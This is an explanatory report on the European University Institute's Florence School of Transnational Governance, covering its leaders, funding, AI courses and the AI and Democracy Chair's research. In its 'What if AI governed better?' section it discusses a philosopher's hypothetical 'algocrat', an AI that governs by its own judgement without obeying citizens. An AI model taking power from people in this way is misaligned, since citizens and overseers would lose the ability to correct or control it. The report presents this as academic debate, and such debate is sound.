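# The Florence School of Transnational Governance and its work on AI governance

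## What the School is, who has led it and who pays for it

The Florence School of Transnational Governance (the School) is the policy school of the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university near Florence. The School opened in 2017 and trains officials, students and mid-career professionals in governance beyond the nation state. Artificial intelligence was not on its first list of subjects, but the School now teaches courses, publishes research and holds expert meetings on it, mostly with money from outside its core budget.

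The School is part of the EUI, which is both an international organisation and a university. European governments founded the EUI by treaty in 1972, and 24 EU member states now belong to it, according to its activity report for 2025. Their representatives sit on a High Council that approves the budget and appoints the senior leaders. The EUI has four departments (history, economics, law, and political and social sciences) that train doctoral researchers. It also includes the School, a large postdoctoral programme and the Robert Schuman Centre, which does policy-oriented research. In total, the EUI has about 700 doctoral researchers and students, and it took in €105.3 million in 2025.

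"Transnational governance" means rule-making and problem-solving across borders by governments and other actors. *EUI School of Transnational Governance*, a profile on the site of IRPA, an Italian institute for research on public administration, lists media, companies and non-governmental organisations among those actors. AI regulation fits the description well. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to the risk of a system or model and applies to companies outside the EU that sell into it. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for most of the remaining rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the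 kind of system.

### Why a doctoral institute wanted a policy school

Renaud Dehousse, then President of the EUI, gave the reasons for creating the School in the institute's activity report for 2017 (EUI, 2018). When the EUI began, Europe had few doctoral schools and few truly international universities. By 2017 it had many of both, and Dehousse wanted the EUI to reach new audiences. The EUI already did research on governance and ran executive training (short courses for working professionals), but the training was scattered across its units. A single school could bring the courses together, sell them better and present the research to policymakers. It would also let the EUI hire in fields that it covered only thinly, and Dehousse named climate policy, gender, and "digital governance and politics".

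Dehousse also gave a financial reason for the School. He said the member states were "increasingly unwilling to invest more in Higher Education at the European level", so the EUI needed to learn fundraising and marketing, and the School was a place to learn them. The School's AI work later grew out of this kind of outside funding.

The EUI set up the School in June 2017. A grant from Erasmus+, the EU's education programme, paid for a pilot phase of executive seminars, fellowships for people working in policy, and invitation-only meetings between academics and policymakers. In November the Commission published plans for a "European Education Area" by 2025, timed for a summit of EU leaders in Gothenburg. In those plans it backed the School as a "pioneer" of European universities, according to the EUI press release *A 'pioneer' of European education*. The endorsement had some political value,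 but it was hardly independent, because the Commission manages Erasmus+, which was already paying for the pilot.

The closest thing to an outside review came in December 2017, from a consultative group under Mario Monti, the former Italian prime minister. The EUI had asked the group for an independent assessment of the plan and advice on the School's position, products and finances. The group called the School "a highly desirable initiative" and thought its transnational focus would give it an advantage in the market. The High Council welcomed the report the same month. The School had then been running for six months and had no graduates, so the group was judging a business plan and a few pilot courses.

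Nothing in this first phase concerned AI directly. In 2017 the EUI ran four executive seminars, on trade and voluntary standards, the defence of liberal democracy, bank resolution and peace-building. The themes being prepared for a future master's degree included "Digital Economy, Society and Politics", with the remark that the internet is transnational by nature and hard to govern. AI entered the School's plans a few years later through this digital theme. IRPA's profile, from the master's first year, lists training on AI regulation and governance last among forthcoming projects.

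### The directors

Miguel Poiares Maduro, a Portuguese law professor and former government minister, led the School from its founding until 2020 and turned it from a proposal into a working unit. The fellowship scheme drew almost 2,000 applications for 18 places in its first round, and the EUI hired the first part-time professors to draft a master's curriculum. The press release of November 2017 gave 2019/2020 as the degree's start date. A few months later, the EUI's report gave 2021, on the Monti group's advice, but the first students arrived in September 2020.

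Alexander Stubb, a former prime minister of Finland, became the School's director in May 2020, according to the EUI's activity report for that year. The School grew quickly in his first full year. It had about 35 people in the spring of 2020, and in a review of the academic year 2020–21 the EUI expected about 200 by the following September. Five full-time professors arrived, the School began its own series of policy papers in December 2020, and in the summer of 2021 it moved into Palazzo Buontalenti, a building in central Florence that the Italian government had made available. Some of this growth came from work done under Maduro. The master's degree had been in preparation since 2017, and according to IRPA, the School won the tender for the European Digital Media Observatory, a large EU project on disinformation, in April 2020.

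Stubb stepped aside to run for the Finnish presidency and formally left in early 2024, when he won the February election and took office on 1 March. Some sources date his departure to 2023 and others to February 2024, probably because they refer to these two separate events. Georgios Papaconstantinou, a former Greek finance minister who already directed the School's executive education, served as acting director during the campaign. He went on to coordinate the School's newest degree, a part-time executive master's that opened in September 2024.

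The EUI did not advertise the directorship until February 2025, a year after Stubb's election. The version of the advertisement that the International Public Policy Association circulated, *Director of the Florence School of Transnational Governance* (2025), required a doctorate, publications of international quality and proven ability in fundraising. It listed contacts "at the highest level in EU institutions" as only desirable. This was a shift towards academia for a school whose first three leaders had all been government ministers.

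The new director, Johanna Mair, fitted the advertisement. Perrett Laver's *Professor Johanna Mair appointed as Director of the Florence School* (2025), the executive search firm's notice of 15 September, introduced Mair as a professor of organisation, strategy and leadership at the Hertie School in Berlin. Mair also co-directed a research lab at Stanford University and studies how organisations deal with problems such as inequality and poverty. The notice gives no start date, but the budget that the High Council adopted that December lists Mair as director at the start of the 2025/26 academic year, which puts the handover in autumn 2025. Maduro, the School's founding director, signed that budget and is now President of the High Council, which decides what the School may spend.

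### Who pays

The School's core funding comes from the EU rather than from the member states that finance most of the EUI's departments. According to IRPA's profile, this funding was €1.7 million in 2017 and €5.6 million in 2020, and was planned to rise to €9.8 million by 2024, when the School was to reach its "cruising speed".

The EUI's *Final budget for 2024* (2023) lists an EU grant of €9.65 million for the School, €150,000 less than planned. The EUI's *Budget 2025* (2024) and *Final Budget Financial Year 2026* (2025) list the same sum. Meanwhile, the EUI budgeted a 5.65% increase in salaries for 2026, and contributions from the member states and the Commission to its general budget rose by about 5% between 2024 and 2026, from €36.0 million to €37.9 million. The School's grant has therefore fallen slightly relative to both its own costs and the funding for the rest of the EUI.

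Outside income was supposed to pay for the School's growth. According to IRPA's profile, tuition fees and project grants were to match the EU's contribution by 2024. In its review of 2020–21, the EUI described the same aim as 50% self-financing within seven years of the School's existence, which also means by 2024.

The School may have been close to that mark early on. Its total income for 2020–21 was €10.9 million, and the EU provided €5.6 million in 2020, which would make the outside share nearly half. This comparison is rough, and the true share was probably lower, because the income figure covers an academic year while the EU figure covers a calendar year in which EU support was still rising. The School's outside share at the 2024 deadline is unknown. The review of 2020–21 had a chapter on fundraising and a figure for total income, but its successor, the EUI's *Relive the 2024-2025 academic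 year in 10 steps*, has neither. The emphasis on fundraising in the 2025 advertisement suggests that the EUI did not consider the matter settled.

Much of this "self-financing" income also comes from the EU. The Commission paid for the disinformation observatory (€2.5 million) and for the first year of a leadership programme for African professionals (€615,000). The European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, gave €1.7 million over five years for a chair in climate policy. The AI and Democracy Chair, the School's main research programme on AI, has money from the Spanish government's department for digitalisation and AI and from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. For the EUI as a whole, EU money made up 62% of external project funding in 2025. The 50% target therefore measures how well the School competes for grants, but is a poor measure of its reliance on EU money, which matters when its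 staff write about EU rules.

In 2021 Google pledged €25 million to a new European fund for work on disinformation and media literacy, which the EUI had set up with the Gulbenkian Foundation of Portugal. The EUI expected the fund to support the School's digital work with €5 million over five years. Google was to have no part in managing the fund, a condition the EUI tied to academic freedom. That is a sensible safeguard against direct interference, but a school may still be less critical of an industry it hopes to receive more money from, and the amounts were large for a school with an income of €10.9 million. The EUI has since drafted an institute-wide framework on ethical funding, which it planned to finish in 2026.

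### The School today, and AI in the EUI's plans

In the academic year 2024–25 the School had 11 full-time and 24 adjunct professors. It admitted 55 students to its two-year master's degree and chose 20 mid-career fellows from 990 applicants. It also ran 41 executive training activities with 1,581 participants, hosted 155 events and published 21 policy papers. The executive master's began that year with 31 participants and had 76 by the autumn of 2026, according to the EUI's *Florence School of Transnational Governance* page. The School has grown, but more slowly than its founders hoped. IRPA's profile gives the full size of the master's programmes as up to 200 students, while the EUI's 2025 job advertisement, *Director for the Florence School of Transnational Governance*, gives 150 as the total for all the School's students, in a community of 300. These are the School's own counts. They are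 good evidence of its size and what it offers, but they don't show whether the teaching is good or has changed any official's decisions.

The School's stated plans for AI are less substantial than the amount of AI work it does would suggest. When the EUI advertised for a new director in 2025, it said the director would be responsible for the School's 2025–2030 strategy, but it mentioned AI only as one of the fields in which the School hosts large, externally funded programmes.

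The EUI's published strategy for 2026 to 2031 covers the whole institute and includes AI both as a research subject and as a tool. Research on AI falls under one of four broad themes, "Knowledge, power and trust in digital society", which is about how societies can use new technology without losing reliable information and democratic debate. A planned Tech Hub is meant to bring engineers and policymakers together with social scientists, starting with digital infrastructure for a European public sphere. The EUI's plans for using AI itself include a searchable map of the institute's research, support for scholars who want to build or fine-tune models, and a "sandbox" for trying out AI in the social sciences and humanities. The strategy contains nothing on the AI Act. It mentions the School only once, in a list of academic units, and gives it no task of its own in AI.

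The EUI's 2026 budget lists ten full-time professors at the School, including Mair. Daniel Innerarity, the Spanish philosopher who holds the AI and Democracy Chair, is not among them, and the budget lists his chair under externally funded projects. If that funding stopped, the School would keep its degrees, its fellows and its €9.65 million, but it would lose the core of its research on AI.

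## What the School teaches about AI, and to whom

The School teaches AI in short courses for working professionals and in its two master's degrees. The earliest record of this teaching is from 2021, when the School ran "policy labs" on AI for policymakers with Stanford University. The EUI's review of 2020–21 mentions the labs in one sentence, without giving a programme or the number of participants. AI was better established by 2025, when two of the roughly 50 open courses in the EUI's *Executive Education 2025 Catalogue* (2025) had AI in the title. The School ran both.

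### An introduction for officials

One of the two was "AI and Governance: Embracing and Harnessing AI for the Public Good". It ran from 28 January to 25 February 2025, in nine two-hour sessions on Zoom, and the full fee was €2,500. On its *AI and Governance* page, the EUI promises "high-level awareness" of AI, both as a technology that needs policy and as one that will change policy in other fields.

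The sessions started with the basics of the technology and the reasons for its sudden rise up the political agenda. They went on to human rights, companies' role in building and governing AI, whether AI narrows or widens inequality, its uses in different policy fields, and where the technology is heading. The course also covered what unites and divides countries on AI governance. It lasted 18 hours, so it cannot have spent more than a few on any one topic.

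Participants spent part of the time in small online groups, where they debated the merits of hard law (binding rules, such as the AI Act) and soft law (voluntary codes and principles). They also represented different countries at mock meetings. This exercise suits the School's purpose well, because an official representing another country may have to defend a policy that their own government rejects, and so has to work out why the other government wants it. Another task was to use online AI resources for a small project, such as a sheet of key figures on the participant's own area of work.

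The School meant the course for officials who write or carry out AI policy in national and regional governments, EU institutions and international organisations. It also invited officials from fields such as education, labour and trade who wanted to know how AI would affect their work, and people working on AI policy in companies, consultancies and NGOs. The course almost had to be introductory because the group was so mixed.

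Georgios Papaconstantinou directed the course and was one of its five instructors. The best-known of the others was José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission and a part-time professor at the School since 2021. Claus Haugaard Sørensen had been a director-general at the Commission, Hussein Kassim is a professor at the University of East Anglia's centre for competition policy, and Gaia Taffoni was a research fellow at the School. None of the five had a post in computer science or at an AI company. They could draw on long experience to teach how the EU makes decisions, but they look less well placed to teach how AI works and where it is going.

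There is no sign of a 2026 edition under the same title. The School may have moved the material into its executive master's degree, which now has an elective called "Artificial intelligence and governance". The EUI already sold places on some of the degree's electives to outsiders in 2025.

### The course on algorithmic fairness

The AI and Democracy Chair organised a three-day course on bias in algorithms in Florence in October 2023 and again in October 2024. The Chair funded the 2024 edition, so participants paid only for their travel and accommodation.

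An invented example shows the kind of problem the course is about. Suppose an employer uses an algorithm to shortlist job applicants. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, including 50 who could do the job well. The algorithm learned from the employer's past hires, who mostly came from group A, so it is better at recognising good candidates from that group.

| Illustration with invented numbers | Group A | Group B |
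|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 50 |
| People on the shortlist | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable people on the shortlist | 40 | 24 |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 80% | 80% |
| Share of suitable applicants who reach the shortlist | 80% | 48% |

An employer who checks only the shortlist will find nothing wrong, because 80% of the shortlisted applicants from each group are suitable. But a suitable applicant has an 80% chance of being shortlisted if they are from group A and a 48% chance if they are from group B.

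The employer could lower the pass mark for group B until 40 suitable people got through. If 20 unsuitable people got through with them, only 67% of group B's shortlist would be suitable, and the algorithm would now be unequal by the other measure. Using a different pass mark for each group might also be unlawful. Better data on group B would ease the conflict, but until the employer has it, someone has to decide which inequality matters more. A programmer can't make that decision alone, which is a good reason to teach the ethics, the technology and the law together, as the course does.

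The first edition of the EUI's *AI & Biases* programme, in 2023, covered hiring in a session on algorithms and personnel selection by Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, an organisational psychologist. Emilia Gómez, of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, taught the foundations of ethical AI, and another session covered facial recognition. Pilar Manchón Portillo, a senior director of engineering at Google, discussed what companies do about fairness. Participants also studied real cases of biased algorithms and role-played the different people such systems affect.

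The teaching staff changed in 2024, when all the instructors held university posts, two of them in the EUI's law department, according to the EUI's *Algorithmic Fairness in AI* page. The course lost an inside view of how a large developer tests its systems, but it no longer had an instructor whose employer is subject to the rules under discussion.

The course hardly changed in length, although its stated hours fell from about 22 to about 15. The 2023 timetable has 16 hours of sessions, and the total comes close to 22 only if lunches and coffee breaks are included.

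In both years the School promised that participants would learn to identify and reduce bias in their own organisations. That is ambitious for a group that includes people with no technical training. In two or three days they can learn to ask a supplier for figures like those in the table, but they would need a specialist to repair a model.

### Digital regulation, and AI inside other courses

Officials who enforce digital rules will find a more suitable course elsewhere in the EUI. The Centre for a Digital Society, which is part of the Robert Schuman Centre and not the School, runs "New Trends in Digital Regulation: AI, Data, and Cooperation in Practice" with the secretariat of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also sets principles for AI. The EUI's *New Trends in Digital Regulation* page lists it as an advanced course for staff of competition, telecoms, data protection and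 financial authorities. The second edition took place on 25–28 May 2026, and the next is due on 12–14 April 2027, with a regular fee of €1,500.

Much of the 2026 edition was practical. In one simulation on the EUI's programme, participants acted as an agency with a new mandate and designed a way to sort AI systems by risk and oversee them. Two officials from the Dutch data protection authority's algorithm team led it with a colleague from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions. Another simulation covered regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority lets organisations test new systems under supervision, and a separate session covered how governments should buy AI. National authorities need these skills to apply the AI Act, and the School's own short courses provide less training in them.

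The second AI entry in the School's 2025 catalogue was a summer school on "agile governance", meaning policymaking that adapts quickly to change. It ran from 8 to 11 July 2025, with about 20 hours of teaching, and the full fee was €2,000. One of the four days covered AI, digital technology and innovation. The EUI's *ETGN Summer School on Agile Governance* page describes AI mostly as a tool for government, for example for making predictions from large data sets, though the course was also meant to cover regulation and trustworthy use.

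AI has since spread into courses on other subjects. A three-week online course on policy communication in March 2026 included the use of AI in policy writing, according to *Executive Certificate in Policy Communications*, a notice from ReSPA, a training body for officials in the Western Balkans. This teaching may matter as much to an ordinary official as a course on AI policy, since many more officials write briefings than AI rules.

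### AI in the degrees

How much students in the two-year Master in Transnational Governance learn about AI depends on what they choose to study. The degree has four areas of specialisation. One of these, "global challenges", has four sub-tracks, which cover climate and environment, migration, security, and "digital". The digital theme in the School's 2017 plans therefore remains, but as a fairly small part of the degree.

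Two courses at the School have AI or related technologies in their titles. Andrea Renda teaches both, "Regulation of Emerging Technologies" and "AI Policy: ethics, policy and governance challenges", according to a staff profile from CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The profile lists them separately from Renda's executive training, so they are probably part of the master's degree. Without a syllabus, it is impossible to tell how technical either course is or how recent its examples are.

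The EUI reports that the degree received full accreditation for six years in December 2024, after an outside review that included a self-assessment and a panel visit. This is better evidence of quality than the School's own counts, but it applies to the degree as a whole and provides little information about the teaching on AI.

AI is easier to find in the School's part-time executive master's, the EUI Global Executive Master. It takes two years, costs €28,000 and normally requires seven years of professional experience. All participants take a first-year module on the basics of data science and the design of policies that use large data sets within ethical and legal limits. In the second year they choose five electives from four tracks, including "Tech and governance".

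To specialise in a track, a participant must take three of its electives and do the final project in the same area. The technology track has only three electives, "Innovation and digital infrastructure", "Regulating digital platforms" and "Artificial intelligence and governance", so anyone who specialises in it has to study AI. Participants on other tracks can take the AI elective as one of their two free choices. The final project has to address a real policy problem facing an organisation, often the participant's own, so an official can spend months working on one use of AI. No list of AI projects is public.

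In a brochure from before the degree opened, the EUI (2023) called the AI elective "Artificial intelligence and government transformation". In its January 2026 brochure, the EUI calls it "Artificial intelligence and governance". The new title is broader, since it can cover rules for companies as well as the use of AI inside the state, but the course content may not have changed.

Some of the degree's teaching comes from other parts of the EUI. The EUI's *Digital Finance Programme* (2025), for example, describes a ten-session online course in January and February 2026 that covers AI in finance alongside blockchain and digital currencies. The Florence School of Banking and Finance runs the course, which also forms part of the executive master's.

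The Policy Leader Fellowship, which brings mid-career professionals to Florence, appears to add little on AI. The EUI lists the fields of the fellows who arrived in September 2024 as security, climate change, disinformation, sustainability and governance. It does not list AI as a separate field, though a fellow could well work on it under disinformation or governance.

### Bias and rights, but little on loss of control

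"AI and Governance" names three harms: bias, misinformation and economic disruption. The fairness course covers discrimination, and the courses for regulators cover enforcement, data protection and cooperation between agencies. None of the course descriptions mentions loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They also don't mention testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) for dangerous abilities. The nearest topic is the "technological frontier", listed last under "AI and Governance". The summer school's description mentions "existential risks", but its examples are climate change, diseases and geopolitical tensions.

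This emphasis is defensible because most officials will deal with AI when their agency buys a system to screen benefit claims or job applications, where the pressing questions are bias and legal rights. A course description is also only a summary, and an instructor may well discuss loss of control even if the description doesn't mention it.

Even so, the gap matters for a school that trains people to govern across borders. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a few companies supply such models worldwide. An official judging whether a company's safety tests are good enough would get little help from the topics the School advertises. The fairness course and "AI and Governance" also date from 2023 to early 2025, and AI has advanced so much since then that any new edition would need updated material on what the systems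 can do.

### How many people take part

The School had 1,581 executive training participants in 2024–25, across all subjects, not only AI. Its seminars had trained just over 500 people in total between the launch and autumn 2020. The growth is real but smaller than it looks, because the recent figure includes climate courses and the training of the European Digital Media Observatory, which offers free online modules on disinformation. The degrees reach far fewer people. The Global Executive Master group that started in September 2026 has 27 members from 23 countries, according to the EUI.

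The EUI doesn't publish how many people the School has trained in AI. In 2024–25, the School ran the fairness course, "AI and Governance" and the summer school. Its training activities that year averaged about 39 participants, so these three would have reached roughly 115 people if they were of average size. The true number is probably lower because free online courses are likely to raise the average, although courses designed for a single client may also have included some AI. Either way, AI training seems to have reached a small minority of the School's participants.

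The EUI's executive education as a whole mainly serves the public sector. According to the EUI's 2026 brochure, national administrations make up 53% of those it works with, EU institutions 22% and the private sector 10%. If the AI courses draw a similar mix, they reach people in a position to use what they learn.

The School's short courses on AI end with a certificate of attendance, and their descriptions mention no examination. The EUI has published no follow-up on what participants did afterwards, so it is unknown whether they use what they learned. The three testimonials on the "AI and Governance" page, which appear under an invitation to hear why "this course is the best", come from people who took other courses, on digital finance, energy regulation and competition policy.

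## Research, policy papers and expert meetings on AI and democracy

Most of the School's research on AI comes from the AI and Democracy Chair, a small team led by Daniel Innerarity. The School founded the Chair with the Institute of Democratic Governance in San Sebastián, which Innerarity directs, and the Spanish government's secretariat for digitalisation and AI.

Innerarity works at the School part-time and is a professor at the University of the Basque Country. The EUI lists five colleagues on the team. Marta Cantero Gamito and Lucía Bosoer edited its handbook on AI in Latin America, and Helga Nowotny is a former president of the European Research Council. Most of the six advisory board members are academics, but one is an adviser from the Commission's research service.

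The Chair's Spanish and EU funding was planned to run from 2021 to 2025, but its first official activity took place only in June 2022. The EUI still listed the Chair in November 2026 but names no funder for the period after 2025. Since the 2026 budget still includes expected outside funding for the Chair, either the Spanish grant continued past its planned end or another funder replaced it.

### Why Innerarity thinks AI cannot take over politics

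In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) argues that AI's ability to replace politics has a limit that no technical progress will remove. In his view, people who hope AI will fix what politicians can't and people who fear it will take decisions away from citizens both wrongly assume that machines could replace politics if they had better data and more computing power.

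The argument starts from the premise that an algorithm needs someone to define a problem and put it in a form a computer can work with. The algorithm can then find a good answer, but it can't judge whether the question made sense or which facts outside its model matter. AI researchers have called a version of this difficulty the "frame problem" since 1969.

Political problems rarely take that form. They are ambiguous, because people disagree about the goal and often about what the problem is. They are also contingent, meaning more than one choice is still open after the experts have reported and everyone has had their say. Innerarity calls a decision political when the right option is still unclear at that point.

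Innerarity sees democracy as a way of coping with ignorance, writing that it "exists because of not knowing". Opposition parties, elections and free criticism help a society notice its mistakes and change course. A government that treated an AI model's output as beyond dispute would lose this way of correcting its mistakes.

The conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. By "epistemically impossible", Innerarity means that AI can't take over by being better at politics, so a society that handed over its central decisions would get worse ones. He doesn't rule out a takeover for other reasons. His argument gives governments a reason not to hand over those decisions, but does little to reassure anyone who fears that they will do it anyway. Governments do adopt automated systems that work badly. In the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's interview *Common sense is the great difference between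 human and artificial intelligence*, Innerarity gives the example of a Dutch benefits system that treated mistakes by migrants who knew little Dutch as fraud.

The 2023 paper is weakest in its account of AI. Innerarity submitted it in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and described algorithms as "if… then" decision trees that sort the world into binary categories. This fits older rule-based software, but language models learn from examples, take account of context and cope with vague instructions. Computers that run on binary code can also give answers that aren't binary, such as a 70% chance of rain. In the later interview Innerarity still said that machines lack common sense and that "everything has to be spelled out for them", which is hard to defend for current models.

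The paper is five pages long and reports no experiment. This matters because whether people handle ambiguous situations better than machines is an empirical question. Researchers could test it by giving both the same messy policy problem and comparing the results.

### Choosing goals and choosing means

Innerarity has a better argument, which depends less on what AI can do. Innerarity (2024), in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, separates the choice of a goal from the search for the best way to reach it. Borrowing from earlier research, he lists six government tasks that suit AI:

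- allocating resources
- analysing large data sets
- making up for a shortage of experts
- predicting scenarios
- handling repetitive procedures
- combining and summarising varied data

Citizens and their representatives should set the goals. Innerarity's example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. It can give as many families as possible the school they want, or it can aim for a social mix in each school. An algorithm can do either, and could also calculate how many first choices the city would have to refuse to improve the mix by a given amount. But the calculation doesn't show how many refusals are acceptable, and the families affected should have a say in that.

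Innerarity also rejects two claims made for algorithmic government. The first is that it would be objective. Data reflect earlier decisions about what to collect, and algorithms can repeat a society's prejudices while looking neutral. The second is that computers could learn what citizens want from their behaviour, as a shopping site does, and give it to them. This "democracy of recommendations", as Innerarity calls it, would confuse what people click on with what they would choose after thinking and arguing about it, and would tie their future to their past preferences.

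Goals and means are harder to separate than Innerarity's theory requires. He lists summarising as a suitable task for AI, yet a summary of 10,000 public comments influences which goals politicians discuss. A paper from IE University in Spain describes European cities and citizens' assemblies that already use AI to turn public input into usable decisions, and presents this as a way to strengthen democracy. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025) also lists AI's contributions to democracy, including transparency and participation, alongside its risks. Innerarity accepts that AI can help governments understand people's preferences, but his theory offers less guidance on how to design such tools well.

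### The critique of "automatic reason"

The Chair's stated aim is to develop a "critical theory of automatic reason". Critical theory comes from a group of German thinkers in Frankfurt who studied how habits of thought can hide power relations. Automatic reason, which Innerarity also calls algorithmic reason, is the habit of treating social questions as problems to be solved by calculation.

Innerarity (2025), in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, traces this habit back to state statistics and bureaucracy, long before computers. He thinks digital systems have changed it in kind, because people once used calculation as a tool and now sometimes leave the decision to the system. When a system learns from data, it also becomes harder to say who is responsible for the result. Innerarity thinks this can happen without anyone hiding the truth, because people stop asking whether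 there is another way to decide.

He uses this idea to criticise two common responses to AI. He argues that codes of ethics, one of these responses, require too little. A search engine that is transparent and treats everyone fairly could pass an ethical review, and only a political judgement would identify the problem of one private company controlling much of the public's access to information.

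A pause in AI development, on the other hand, would go too far. In 2023 scientists and technology executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. Innerarity replies that a pause could push research out of sight, would benefit some companies more than others and might delay useful work in medicine. These are fair concerns. He also asks how the threat can be so grave if six months are enough to deal with it. This is a poor objection, because the six months were meant for agreeing on rules. He argues too that talk of catastrophe exaggerates what AI can do and distracts from present problems. This argument is now much weaker, because AI has become far more capable since then.

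Innerarity proposes a form of control that doesn't require people to follow every step a machine takes. He recalls an English law of 1865 that limited motor vehicles to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead carrying a red flag. Later generations found better ways to make cars safe. The comparison is encouraging only if AI's accidents, like those of early cars, are small enough to learn from.

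The book won a Spanish essay prize before publication. In *Reseña de Innerarity,D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, Urteaga (2026) praises the book's rigour and remarks that it raises more questions than it answers. Urteaga works at the same university as Innerarity, so the review is only modest evidence of how others see the book.

Innerarity's publications on AI also overlap a good deal, so the Chair has produced fewer separate arguments than publications. The last chapter of the book covers the same material as the 2023 paper under nearly the same headings, and the chapter on governance follows the 2024 article. Innerarity (2025), in *Governance of Algorithms*, also opens like that article.

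### What if AI governed better?

*The Perfect Politician*, a chapter by the IE University philosopher Lechterman, starts from the possibility that Innerarity rules out. It is a good test of Innerarity's position, though it was not written as a reply and there seems to be no published exchange between the two. The idea of handing power to AI has some support. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans and over 75% of Chinese respondents favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI.

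Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has read everything in digital form and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want but doesn't have to obey them. If it reliably governed better than elected politicians, anyone who values democracy for its results would have to accept it, and Lechterman says handing over power would become a "moral obligation".

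Another defence of democracy is that it gives everyone equal power and so treats nobody as inferior. Lechterman doubts that this is a strong argument against an algocrat, which is not a person and would not live among citizens as a member of a ruling class. A third, stronger defence is that people have an interest in seeing the laws they live under as their own work, which they could not do under an algocrat, however good its laws were. Lechterman is still unsure how much this matters, since many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice.

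Innerarity has two possible answers. He could say that "better" has no agreed meaning in politics, so there is no neutral test for the algocrat to pass. This works for disputes like the one over New York's schools, but less well for results that nearly everyone wants, such as fewer deaths from disease. He could also appeal to consent. In the 2023 paper he says that democracy's legitimacy comes from the people's authorisation, not from the quality of its decisions, and that this would hold even if algorithms could run the whole process. As AI improves, he has to rely more on this second answer. He gives it about a paragraph in that paper, far less than he gives to the limits of machines.

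Like the other philosopher, Lechterman objects to government by data, arguing that online behaviour is a poor guide to what people value and that inferring preferences leaves out public debate.

### Advice to governments

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, commissioned Innerarity's report *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), which he wrote in collaboration with the Chair. The report recommends audits of algorithms, labels on AI-generated content, a right to contest automated decisions and treating data as a public good. It also recommends that parliamentary committees look ahead so that AI rules don't go out of date too quickly.

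Innerarity's most specific recommendation is that independent bodies check systems before harm occurs, because large companies can easily pay fines and some damage cannot be undone. Most of his other recommendations are general. A ministry would still have to decide which systems to audit, who should audit them and what would count as a failure.

The Chair's largest joint project is the Ibero-American Network for Democracy and AI, which it launched in October 2022 to connect experts in Spain, Portugal and Latin America. An early seminar covered regulatory sandboxes, according to the EUI's *Activities & Events*. Its speakers included a researcher from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and an official from the Spanish secretariat that funds the Chair.

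The network's main product is *REDemocracIA* (Cantero Gamito and Bosoer, 2025), a handbook on a democratic approach to AI in the region. It draws on a series of discussions with specialists in technology, law and public policy, and with people from companies and civil society. Each chapter takes one problem of AI governance and offers a way to analyse it, with recommendations based on human rights.

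The main advice is that Latin American countries should write rules for their own circumstances. The editors point to the power of a few technology companies, a shortage of local resources for developing AI, and outside legal influences, including the AI Act. To its credit, the EU-funded team doesn't simply recommend EU law to everyone else. The editors also want governments, universities, companies and civil society to coordinate their work, which is sensible but hard to disagree with. Discussions like these help show which problems people in a region care about, but they are a weaker guide to which rules would work. To judge that, a government would want evidence from places that have tried them.

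The team launched the handbook in March 2025 in Santiago, Chile, at a conference it organised with the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC). More than 2,000 people followed the event in person or online, according to the EUI. The handbook is available in Spanish and English, and the first Spanish version is marked as replaced in the EUI's repository.

AI is less prominent in the School's policy papers. The subjects of the 21 papers from 2024–25 included AI, climate governance, disinformation and health, but the EUI doesn't say how many papers covered each. The mid-career fellows contributed four policy papers that year. The Chair has also published in the School's other short series. Innerarity published a paper on data and the pandemic in 2021, and in 2022 he and three colleagues published *Neither fish nor fowl*, a policy brief on the challenges of democratic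 AI.

### Closed meetings and public lectures

The Chair held a policy dialogue every year from 2022 to 2025. The first, in June 2022, was on the democratic challenges of AI. Participants in the second, held on 22–23 May 2023 while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, discussed whether AI threatens democracy and how it could support democratic institutions. In May 2025, more than 28 experts met to discuss how to empower people in the age of AI.

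The 2023 meeting was by invitation only and held under the Chatham House rule. The EUI's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* states that nobody may publicly attribute a view to any participant. The rule lets an official criticise their own government's policy, or a company employee admit to a problem, without being publicly named.

It also makes the meetings hard to judge from outside. The public can't tell whether a recommendation came from a regulator, an academic or a company that would profit from it, whether anyone objected, or whether any official changed their mind. The organisers planned a policy brief after the 2023 dialogue, but it can only give their own account of what the group concluded.

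Participants may still discuss their own contributions. IE University's *Policy Dialogue on AI & Democracy* (2024) reports that Lechterman attended on 30–31 May 2024 and spoke about the different meanings of "democratising" AI. The Chair therefore does invite people whose arguments challenge its own.

Nowotny gave the first annual lecture in January 2023, on whether democracy will survive AI, and the Chair put a recording online. Luciano Floridi of Yale University spoke in January 2024 about AI as a new form of agency, and the philosopher John Tasioulas gave the lecture in January 2025.

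### The search for a full-time professor

The School has tried to hire a full-time specialist in digital policy. In December 2022 it advertised a chair in digital politics, economy and society, almost the same title as the digital theme in its 2017 plans. In May 2025 it advertised again, for either one full professor or two assistant professors. The EUI's *Chair (or Assistant Professors) in Digital Governance and Policy Innovation* (2025) lists the use and regulation of AI among the possible specialities, along with data, cybersecurity and digital infrastructure.

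The post could fill a gap, because Innerarity's Chair is part-time and mainly philosophical, and the School said it would consider people with doctorates in computer science or engineering for the new post. The new professor would teach master's students and executives on a five-year contract that could be extended by three years. The School also asked for a proven ability to attract funds.

Interviews were due in September 2025, and the School hoped the new professor would start in January 2026. The EUI does not appear to have announced an appointment.

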